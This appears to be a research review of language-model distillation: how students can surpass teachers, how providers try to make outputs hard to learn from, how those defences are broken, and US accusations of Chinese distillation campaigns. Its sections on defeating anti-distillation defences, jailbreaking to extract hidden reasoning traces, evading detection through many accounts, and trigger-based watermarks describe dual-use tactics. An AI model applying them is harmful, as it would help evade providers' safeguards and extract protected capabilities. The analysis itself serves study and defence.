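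*Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the imitation loss but varies its weight from token to token. For each token, it estimates c, the effect that moving towards the teacher would have on the student's reward, and sets the weight to 1 + λc within fixed bounds. The imitation loss therefore counts more on tokens where following the teacher is estimated to raise the reward, and less where it is estimated to lower it.

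Park and colleagues stop treating the teacher as a target at all. They take the ordinary RL update g at each token and the direction d in which RL had earlier moved the teacher's own predictions, and they train on

g + λ(d·g)d

This stretches the part of the update along d. If g is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and λ is 0.5, the new update is (4.5, 4). When g is zero, the new update is zero too, so the teacher affects how fast the student learns but not where learning stops.

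Yang and colleagues add no new rewards. They compare the teacher's probability q with the probability r from a reference model, and train the student to overshoot the teacher:

log p = log q + (λ − 1)(log q − log r) + constant

In the same-size tests, the reference model is the teacher before its RL. Suppose RL raised the probability of one of two possible tokens from 0.2 to 0.4. Ordinary distillation (λ = 1) would aim for 0.4, while λ = 1.25 goes beyond the teacher and aims for about 0.46. The difference between the teacher before and after RL contains information from training that somebody has already paid for. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable.

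The results depend heavily on the relative size of the two models:

| Study | Teacher → student (billions of parameters) | Test | Teacher (%) | Ordinary on-policy distillation (%) | New method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 4 → 8 | Mathematics | 38.7 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 → 4 | Mathematics | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 → 4 | Mathematics | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 |
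| Wang and colleagues | 4 → 1.7 | Mathematics | 34.1 | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 → 1.7 | Code | 52.7 | 43.4 | 48.4 |
| Park and colleagues | 8 → 1.7 | AIME 2024 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 33.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 30 → 4 | Mathematics | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | 30 → 1.7 | Mathematics | 59.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

Students at least as large as their teachers outperformed them. Students whose teachers were nearly five or more times their size stayed far behind, even with the new methods. Park and colleagues average each student's scores from five points during training, so the final scores were probably somewhat higher than those in the table.

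The one smaller student that passed its teacher did so narrowly. Wang and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, chosen on the test problems, and the student passed the teacher at only one of the five values of λ they tried. It scored 35.0% at 0.4, but 27.8% at 0.3 and 33.1% at 0.5. The teacher also had plenty of room to improve, since the same 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.2% on these tests after RL. The student was still behind in code. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) gives a formal condition for passing a teacher overall: the student's advantage where it is better must outweigh its deficit elsewhere. If mathematics and code count equally, this student averages 41.7% and its teacher 43.4%.

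Park and colleagues' result with the larger student is much more robust. On a set of logic puzzles, a teacher that solved only 29% helped a student reach about 88%. The reward made it possible for students to surpass the teacher, while the teacher's guidance reduced the training needed. Across the main tests, students guided by a weak teacher needed 33% to 67% fewer updates to reach the teacher's level than students trained by RL alone.

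Imitating a weaker model without rewards is riskier. According to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), it lowers a strong student's performance and damages its existing general abilities. The paper instead transfers only the difference between a stronger and a weaker model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly transfers the change that RL made to the teacher. Park and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks where the teacher averaged 44.0%. The first method reached 49.2% and the second only 37.8%, while their own method, which also uses a checker, reached 60.8%.

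Some of these gains may not come from the teacher. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, replaced the teacher's scores with one fixed penalty on the 20% of tokens that the student had considered least likely. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved about as much on AIME 2024 as it did with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. A refined version, which penalised tokens more where the student was uncertain, reached 50.0%, while ordinary on-policy distillation reached 35.1%. Larger teachers also gave less useful scores. One with 235 billion parameters penalised 97.8% of the student's correct final answers and 96.6% of its incorrect ones, probably because the student's text was unlike the teacher's own.

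Ding and Zhang had switched off their student's built-in mode for long reasoning, and under the fixed penalty its answers grew to about 12,000 tokens. The training may therefore have revived a skill the model already had. Yang and colleagues also started from students with this mode off, so their gains may have the same explanation. A developer trying to catch up cannot expect a penalty on unlikely tokens to give its model an ability the model has never had.

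### Removing the teacher's errors

An imitator can also do better than its sources if their mistakes differ. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. The gain came from low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable move more often. If many players usually find the right move but blunder in different ways, the right move is the most probable one, so the model chooses it more often and blunders less.

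Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used invented facts to test whether a student model can surpass its teachers. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and made different errors about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The training was pure imitation in both cases, so the improvement over the experts came from their variety and from how the model picked its answers.

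A follower with a single teacher has much less variety to draw on. It can ask the same question many times and keep the most common answer, which removes random slips but not mistakes that the teacher makes consistently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, used such votes, without any correct answers from outside, to filter the teacher's answers for SFT and to train a reward model for RL. Their 3-billion-parameter student scored 83.0% on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, while its 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 81.0%. Both scored about 40% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and on a harder variant of GSM8K the student scored 64.2% and the teacher 68.2%.

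Filtering contributed almost nothing to the student's gain. SFT on all the teacher's answers gave 79.8% on GSM8K, and SFT on the filtered ones gave 79.9%. Guha and colleagues found something similar for reasoning traces. Nearly all the rest of the gain came with RL, during which the student could practise even on questions where the teacher had no consistent answer. The same student reached only 82.6% with a 70-billion-parameter teacher that scored 93.2%. This was slightly less than with the weaker teacher, so the student's own size seems to have become the limit.

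### Combining several teachers

A student can know more than any one of its teachers if the teachers know different things. Abreu and colleagues show that this requires each teacher to supply more of the training data on the subjects it knows best. Developers who merge specialist models do this by sending mathematics problems to the mathematics teacher and coding problems to the coding teacher.

Training one student on several teachers is now common. DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven in-house specialist models. Its developers had already trained six of the specialists with reinforcement learning, but they turned off all rewards for correct answers while merging the seven into one model.

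Merging specialist teachers into one student mostly broadens the student's abilities rather than raising them above the teachers'. When Yang and colleagues merged a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist by ordinary on-policy distillation, the student scored within a point of each specialist in that specialist's field. With overshooting, it beat the mathematics specialist by 1.7 points and the coding specialist by 0.8. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) reports a student with 1.5 billion parameters that beat the best of three teachers of the same size on five of nine benchmarks. Its training matched the teachers' internal activations as well as their outputs, which requires access to the teachers' weights. Park and colleagues merged four puzzle specialists into a student twice their size, which averaged 58.8% compared with the specialists' 44.7%. Ordinary distillation from the same specialists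 gave only 43.1%, so the surplus came from the rewards used in training rather than from the merger.

Unlike a rival company's model, these teachers are closely related to their students. When Ma and colleagues replaced their own specialists with an outside teacher of 235 billion parameters, their student's score fell from 0.94 to 0.60 (where 1 is the specialists' level), and with a second form of the loss it fell to −1.19. A follower could instead collect text from several rival models, which have different strengths, but the models' errors are probably far from independent because their developers train on much of the same web text.

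### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Nvidia ran the experiment closest to the case of a follower with a far larger teacher. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that learned by SFT from a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and then went through several stages of RL. It beat R1, a model almost fifty times its size, on every competitive programming benchmark in the comparison. The problems all dated from after the cutoff of Nvidia's training data. A customer of an API that returned reasoning traces could have trained a model the same way. But competitive programming is a narrow field in which tests can check every solution, and success there is weak evidence that small students can overcome their lack of broad knowledge.

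Researchers disagree about how much RL can improve a distilled model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. By this measure, a model distilled from R1 could solve problems that its base model could not, while models trained with RL could solve only what their base models already could. If that holds generally, a follower's own RL would eventually stop improving its distilled model, and the follower would need a new teacher or a stronger base model. But the limit is not firm, since Ding and Zhang used no teacher and still more than doubled the share of problems that their student solved at least once in 32 attempts.

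A developer can also build a temporary teacher from its own model. In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) started with mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. They made a copy that used more subnetworks per token, repaired the resulting faults by distilling from the original, improved the copy with RL and then distilled it back into the original. The final model often outperformed the copy, and it scored up to 6.5 points higher than the original did when trained directly with RL. The copy did not require a stronger model from another developer, but it did require RL and more computation per token.

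### What passing a teacher would cost a follower

Customers of a closed model can use few of these methods. Both overshooting and Park and colleagues' method require the teacher's token probabilities, and they work best, or only, with the model from which the teacher's developer started RL. With an API that returns only text, customers can still use voting, collect answers from several teachers, or do SFT followed by their own RL. Of these, only SFT followed by RL has taken a student past a much larger teacher, and only in one field.

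Size ratios may also mislead, because a serious follower trains a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, not 4 billion. Its student might be nearly as large as the leader's model and differ mainly in how much training it has had. If so, the same-size experiments would be the better guide. Ordinary distillation closed the gap almost completely in those experiments, but the teacher and student shared the same pretraining, which a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has not been able to match. No published experiment reproduces a follower's position at full scale.

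The experiments show that a student can surpass its teacher, but they give no reason to expect this from imitation alone. A developer trying to catch up would also have to pay for RL, tasks with checkable answers, specialist models or more pretraining. Leading developers can buy all of these too, usually in larger amounts.

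## Experiments on making outputs harder to learn from

A developer that wants to distill a frontier model without access to its weights has to train on the text that the model's provider sells. The provider could try to make that text harder to learn from, but customers pay for the same text. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a developer who wants to train a model on it. The provider usually cannot tell from a single request which of the two is asking.

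Researchers mostly score a defence by how much accuracy a student loses by training on protected outputs and how much accuracy the teacher's own answers lose. The teacher's drop in accuracy is an imperfect proxy for the harm to customers, who also want quick answers and explanations they can follow.

### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

The crudest defence is to return answers without any working. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested this and eight other settings, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The student scored 67.8% on MATH-500 after training on complete answers to 10,000 prompts, but 31.4% after training on answers without the working. Its programming performance did not fall, because a program itself shows how the problem is solved. This defence also affects customers, who can no longer see how the teacher solved a problem.

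The other settings gave almost no protection. The student scored 69.4% on MATH-500 when another model had thoroughly paraphrased every answer, slightly more than without a defence. Cutting answers short made little difference. Jiang also replaced 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, which customers would also have received. The student did about as well at mathematics and programming, and only its rating for conversation fell, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

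The APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return the full answer with only a summary of the reasoning trace. Allouah and colleagues compared full traces, summaries and bare answers in their experiments with commercial models. On GSM8K, their Llama-3.2-3B student learned far more from full traces than from bare answers. It learned less from summaries than from full traces, but still made clear gains. On MATH, the student did not learn much more from full traces than from bare answers, so hiding the traces could protect little.

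In all these experiments, the students' training ended with distillation, but a developer serious about catching up would keep training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when reinforcement learning (RL) follows. They used a weak open model to rebuild approximate reasoning from summaries and answers, trained Llama-3.2-3B on the result, and then applied RL. With an open-weight teacher, they could compare this student with one trained on the teacher's real reasoning traces. The student trained on rebuilt reasoning did worse after distillation, but after RL the gap on the harder mathematics tests had essentially closed. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

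According to Javaheri and colleagues, distillation increases the range of problems a student model can solve, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably. Rough reasoning seems to be good enough for the distillation stage. At least one developer behind the frontier may have had the same idea. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses the Chinese company Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

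### Antidistillation sampling

A company could instead keep showing the reasoning but change how the teacher picks its words. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, favour tokens that the teacher considers plausible but that would make a student worse. Since the company does not know the follower's model, it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, the proxy student. At a temperature of 1, the teacher picks token k with a probability proportional to

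q(k | hₜ) × exp(λΔₖ)

Here q is the teacher's normal probability, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Δₖ estimates how much training on token k would harm the proxy. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually picks the token it originally ranked second.

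Computing Δₖ directly would mean a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut. Let θ be the proxy's parameters and g the gradient of its loss on, say, mathematics problems, which is the direction in which its mathematics gets worse fastest. Training on token k moves θ along ∇log p(k), so the loss changes in proportion to g·∇log p(k). The same product is also the rate at which log p(k) changes when θ moves along g, which is easy to measure:

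Δₖ ≈ [log p(k | hₜ; θ + εg) − log p(k | hₜ; θ)] / ε

where ε is a very small number. The company keeps two copies of the proxy, one slightly worse at mathematics than the other, and compares their probabilities. Running each copy once gives Δₖ for the whole vocabulary.

The teacher in the tests was the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. At one setting, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems, but training on its traces made the student perform worse than before. Raising the teacher's temperature can harm the student as much, but only once the teacher's accuracy has fallen to 20%.

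This improves on adding noise, but 70% is still a poor score for a teacher that solves 87% of GSM8K undefended. The traces also become harder to read. In one example from Allouah and colleagues, the defended teacher repeated the question and a string of irrelevant words, and never reached a solution. Newer proposals try to reduce these losses in accuracy and readability. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only the parts of a trace that influence a student most, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues for judging defences on fluency and usability as well as accuracy.

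### Students that adapt to the defence

Savani and colleagues tested a passive student, which trains on everything it receives and treats every example alike. Allouah and colleagues model the situation as a game instead:

min over the released teacher, max over the student's weighting, of the average value v(x, y)

Here v measures how much the answer y to prompt x helps a student. The released teacher must stay within a set KL divergence of the original, so that customers still get good answers. The student can only reweight the examples it receives, also within a limit, to favor those likely to help it most. For a fixed v, the teacher's best response is to multiply the probability of each answer by exp(−λv). Antidistillation sampling is approximately this rule, with v computed from the proxy's gradients.

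Allouah and colleagues also derive a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which treats an answer as valuable when the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy does. The rule then becomes a blend of the two models, q^(1−γ) × s^γ, where s is the proxy's probability and γ its share. They tested both defences with the same three models that Savani and colleagues had used:

| Test and defence | Teacher (%) | Passive student (%) | Adaptive student (%) | Time to generate answers |
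|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's score by 5 points, the passive student's by 23, and the adaptive student's by only 5. Against the adaptive student, the defence therefore hurts customers and the follower about equally, and answers take almost three times as long to generate. The adaptive student's result is a lower bound on what a follower could recover, because that student used no extra queries and only changed how much weight it gave to text it already had.

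In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) allowed extra queries. Cleaning up the collected text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When they also repeated questions that had drawn wrong answers, averaging two queries per question, the student recovered almost completely from the milder settings. Stronger settings need more repeats, but they also force honest customers to ask again more often. A follower that sent no more queries per question than such a customer would need still recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. One optional API input feature, which DeepSeek provides and Anthropic has removed from its recent models, was enough to undo most of the remaining protection.

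RL weakens this defence too. Javaheri and colleagues trained a student with half a billion parameters on protected traces from a teacher with 1.5 billion. When the protection cut the teacher's accuracy by a tenth or by nearly a third, the student caught up with one trained on unprotected traces after both had gone through RL. It also did better than a student trained by RL alone. The damage to the student lasted only at a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, which would make the teacher impossible to sell.

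### Rewriting the traces

A second model can rewrite each trace before the customer sees it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to rewrite the traces, and another model to search for the rewriting instruction that most harmed the performance of a set of proxy students. The teacher was again the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 57.7% after training on the original traces and 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones, while the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%.

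Although these numbers suggest that the defence has almost no downside, it seems to work mostly by removing the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues examined the published GSM8K data and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The student's 8.6% is not far from the 3% that bare answers produced in their own experiments. This probably also explains why paraphrasing the rewritten traces did not help the student, since there was hardly anything left to paraphrase.

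The teacher's improvement is also misleading. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues attribute it to the rewriting model, which is about seventeen times larger and corrected the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct its mistakes.

### Giving near-copies to coordinated accounts

A follower that collects millions of answers through one account is easy to spot, so it has a reason to use many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make the extra accounts less useful. Software picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. In this method, the seed depends on the topic of the question and on how many questions about that topic the account has already asked. If fifty accounts each send their third question about quadratic equations, all fifty answers come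 from the same random numbers and are likely to resemble one another. A customer with one account sees no difference, because each answer still follows the teacher's normal probabilities and is independent of the customer's other answers.

With K accounts sending T requests each, the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks as 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of the scheme, where every request is the same, the gap shrinks only as 1/√T, so with fifty accounts it is about seven times larger than normal. If the requests cover N topics, the gap shrinks as 1/√(NT), so the defence has the most effect when a follower uses many accounts to copy a narrow skill.

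The teacher in the language experiments was a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. It answered each question in ten different wordings, and answers to similar questions shared a seed 70% of the time.

| Test | Student | Before training (%) | Ordinary answers (%) | Protected answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
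| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of the gain from distillation. This protection is modest, but the defence has almost no effect on ordinary users. The main exception is an organisation that legitimately uses many accounts, such as a research group running a large evaluation, which would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence weakens as questions cover more topics, and that a follower might work out how the provider groups questions and plan around it. They did not test the defence against such a follower, or with any RL after distillation.

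### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark may let a company show that distillation happened, though it does not prevent it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues used their rewriting method to insert a secret association, a trigger paired with a target, into 10% of the teacher's traces. A student trained on those traces learns the association, so the company can test a suspect model by asking it about the trigger. With five test questions, they detected the watermark in 100% of trials on Llama-3.1-8B and 98% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 55% on Llama-3.2-3B. Using twenty questions raised the lowest rate to 99%. The test wrongly flagged models that had not trained on the marked traces in at most 2% of trials. Watermarking did not reduce the teacher's accuracy, and attempts to remove the watermark lowered the student's accuracy but left the watermark detectable.

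Mansurov and colleagues found that a teacher's triggered refusals hardly ever pass to a student through sampled text, but their training data never contained the trigger. Watermarking deliberately puts the trigger in the data, so their result doesn't contradict this one.

Older watermarks shift the teacher's choice of words and use statistics to detect the shift in the student. One of these detected almost nothing in the two Llama students. Another, based on synonyms, detected nearly every student but also falsely flagged at least three-quarters of the models that had not been trained on the teacher's outputs. Five or twenty questions may be too few for a statistical test. Diao and colleagues cite earlier work in which such traces survived even when only a small part of the training data carried the watermark.

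Even a reliable watermark detection doesn't prove that a developer queried the teacher, because people post AI-written text online and the developer could have picked up the watermark from web data. Detection could still support a legal claim or a decision to close accounts, but only after the developer has trained its model.

### How much longer a follower might need

None of these experiments measured time, so they give only indirect evidence of how much the defences would increase a follower's lag. The common ways around a defence require more queries, some processing of the text, and RL. Doubling the queries would double what the follower pays for the teacher's answers, but this would still be small compared with the cost of a large training run. A competitive follower needs RL anyway. On this evidence, a well-funded follower would probably lose weeks or months to such defences rather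 than years, while a small developer that cannot afford RL might lose much more.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because the students had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and most of the tests were school-style mathematics. A larger student might need less help to fill the gaps in a summary. On frontier problems, however, the missing steps may be ones that no follower's model can supply, so hiding them could protect the leader far better than it does in school-style mathematics.

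Much of what followers now want to copy cannot be hidden in this way. A customer who hires an AI agent to repair software has to receive the commands and the edited code, which demonstrate the skill. Protecting reasoning traces also does not stop a follower from using the teacher to grade its own model's work or to write practice tasks. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists both methods as common.

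Javaheri and colleagues conclude that providers should look for patterns across many related requests instead of altering single answers. They say companies so far seem to detect such patterns mostly after the fact. Real-time detection would combine well with shared seeds, because limits on each account would push a follower towards using many accounts, and shared seeds would make those accounts less useful.

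## What US companies and agencies report

Since January 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Most of the evidence they have described concerns traffic. A provider's logs can show which accounts sent requests, how many they sent and what they asked for, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. The accusers' conclusions often go beyond traffic and explain how the Chinese companies came to have strong models.

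### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) says both companies claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but neither he nor the companies published it. According to Interconnects, the most specific charge was that DeepSeek had used jailbreaks to get the reasoning traces that OpenAI's API normally hides. After DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, some developers said the company had also trained it on Google's Gemini.

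OpenAI made a fuller case on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. It relied on activity it had observed on its own platform and on an internal review. The review suggested that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries that concealed where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Customers of an API nearly always use it through code, so the automation alone is weak evidence of distillation. The concealment is more suspicious, but OpenAI doesn't sell to customers in China, so a DeepSeek engineer who only wanted help with programming would also have had to conceal where the requests came from.

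### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic was the first to give numbers, saying on 23 February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, it accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. Reuters reported the letter two weeks later in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the think tank SCSP, lists Alibaba's alleged targets.

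| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grades to use as rewards in RL; uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; use and coordination of tools |
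| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents' reasoning; software engineering; long tasks |

For its February accusations, Anthropic compared IP addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests. Anthropic inferred their purpose from patterns in the content that few ordinary customers would produce, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill.

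The case against MiniMax is the most informative, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The quick switch suggests that MiniMax valued having a newer teacher. But more than half the traffic apparently did not move, which fits the experiments in which the strongest model was not always the best teacher.

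Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and used almost 25,000 accounts. On these figures, the campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Checking accounts one by one would therefore miss most of such a campaign. Reuters reported that Anthropic linked the operators to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, but did not report how Anthropic made the link.

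### The government's accusations

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign companies, mostly Chinese, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He argued that this lets them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February.

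The accusations became more specific after 16 July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said that the government was "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between methods of access to avoid detection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also defended "legitimate" distillation that makes models smaller and more efficient. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction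 could give the government a basis for acting against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

It is unclear from Bessent's remark what he meant by watermarks. If he meant marks that providers had put in their models' text, a Chinese model could have picked them up from the web. He might also have been referring loosely to models that call themselves Claude. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert attributes this behaviour in Chinese models to supervised fine-tuning on collected outputs, including reasoning traces. Lambert is a prominent sceptic about the effect of distillation, but he accepts that Chinese developers use it.

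On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and say DeepSeek's published training cost is misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) notes that being aware of a campaign is not the same as directing it.

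The agencies list the models each company allegedly used and what it wanted from them. DeepSeek allegedly sought skills including legal work, creative writing and acting as an agent. Moonshot allegedly collected data for supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering and mathematics, and StepFun allegedly wanted coding and agent skills for its Step 4 model. According to the agencies, Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 alone by mid-2026.

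Some of the listed conduct is not distillation from a restricted model. The agencies list MiniMax's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop MiniMax's software. That may have broken Anthropic's rules, but a company can use a coding tool without training on its output. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI makes freely available.

The agencies treat the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is the core of the strategy. The scale shows that the companies wanted the data badly enough to pay for it and to evade repeated bans, but not how much of their models' ability came from it. That depends on how much of the data the companies used, at what stage of training, and what their models could already do.

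### What the traffic could have contributed

SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts, which are lower bounds for different periods. The counts could be too low because they leave out traffic that Anthropic failed to detect and everything the companies collected from other providers. They could also be too high, since Anthropic says that resellers mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and it may have attributed some ordinary use to the wrong people.

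On the day Anthropic published the February figures, Lambert argued in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were little more than an experiment, probably by a small team that much of the company knew nothing about. He expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model. He also doubted that DeepSeek was using Claude as a grader during a live reinforcement learning run, because its access was spread over too many accounts.

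150,000 exchanges look less trivial when counted in tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the larger campaigns, and at that length DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset that turned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models into strong reasoners had about 4 billion. But those models had never learned to reason at length, whereas DeepSeek already had R1 and its own RL to build on. Lambert is probably right about DeepSeek's use of Claude, though more because of DeepSeek's existing model and training than because the number of exchanges is small. His argument also doesn't cover whatever DeepSeek took from OpenAI, for which no comparable count is public.

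By contrast, he estimated that the other two campaigns, by Moonshot and MiniMax, together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly by MiniMax, and that this could meaningfully improve a model in post-training. Epoch AI's rough estimate is 100 billion, which is still five times the 20 billion tokens used for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning.

All of these estimates depend on the length of an exchange, which Anthropic has not published. The agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which would mean roughly a thousand tokens per exchange if taken literally. An AI agent that repairs software may send fifty requests for a single task, and each request usually repeats most of the text so far. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover about 260,000 tasks and contain far less distinct text than the total number of tokens implies. Those tasks would still make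 a large training set for one skill.

In the largest campaign, Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges would contain 290 to 720 billion tokens at Lambert's token lengths. If all of them were output tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's price, they would cost $12 million to $29 million. The real cost was probably lower, because much of the text would have been input, which is cheaper, and because Chinese companies saved money by sharing bulk subscriptions, according to the agencies. Spending millions would suggest that the operators valued the data, but the sum is a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

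Lambert concludes that distillation is not crucial to these companies' post-training results, and that its effect would be hard to express as months of lag. He argues that volume is a crude measure because fitting another model's outputs into a training pipeline is a research problem. But he expects large gains when a follower enters a field it has not yet trained for. His later essay gives the example of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A follower could use an initial set of a frontier model's answers in that field as a starting point for its own SFT and RL.

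Part of Lambert's argument supports the idea that followers depend on leaders. A company that has money but cannot buy enough chips can pay an API provider to generate training data on the provider's hardware, using computation the company could not have done itself. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for any developer, including the American team behind Olmo 3, which he worked with.

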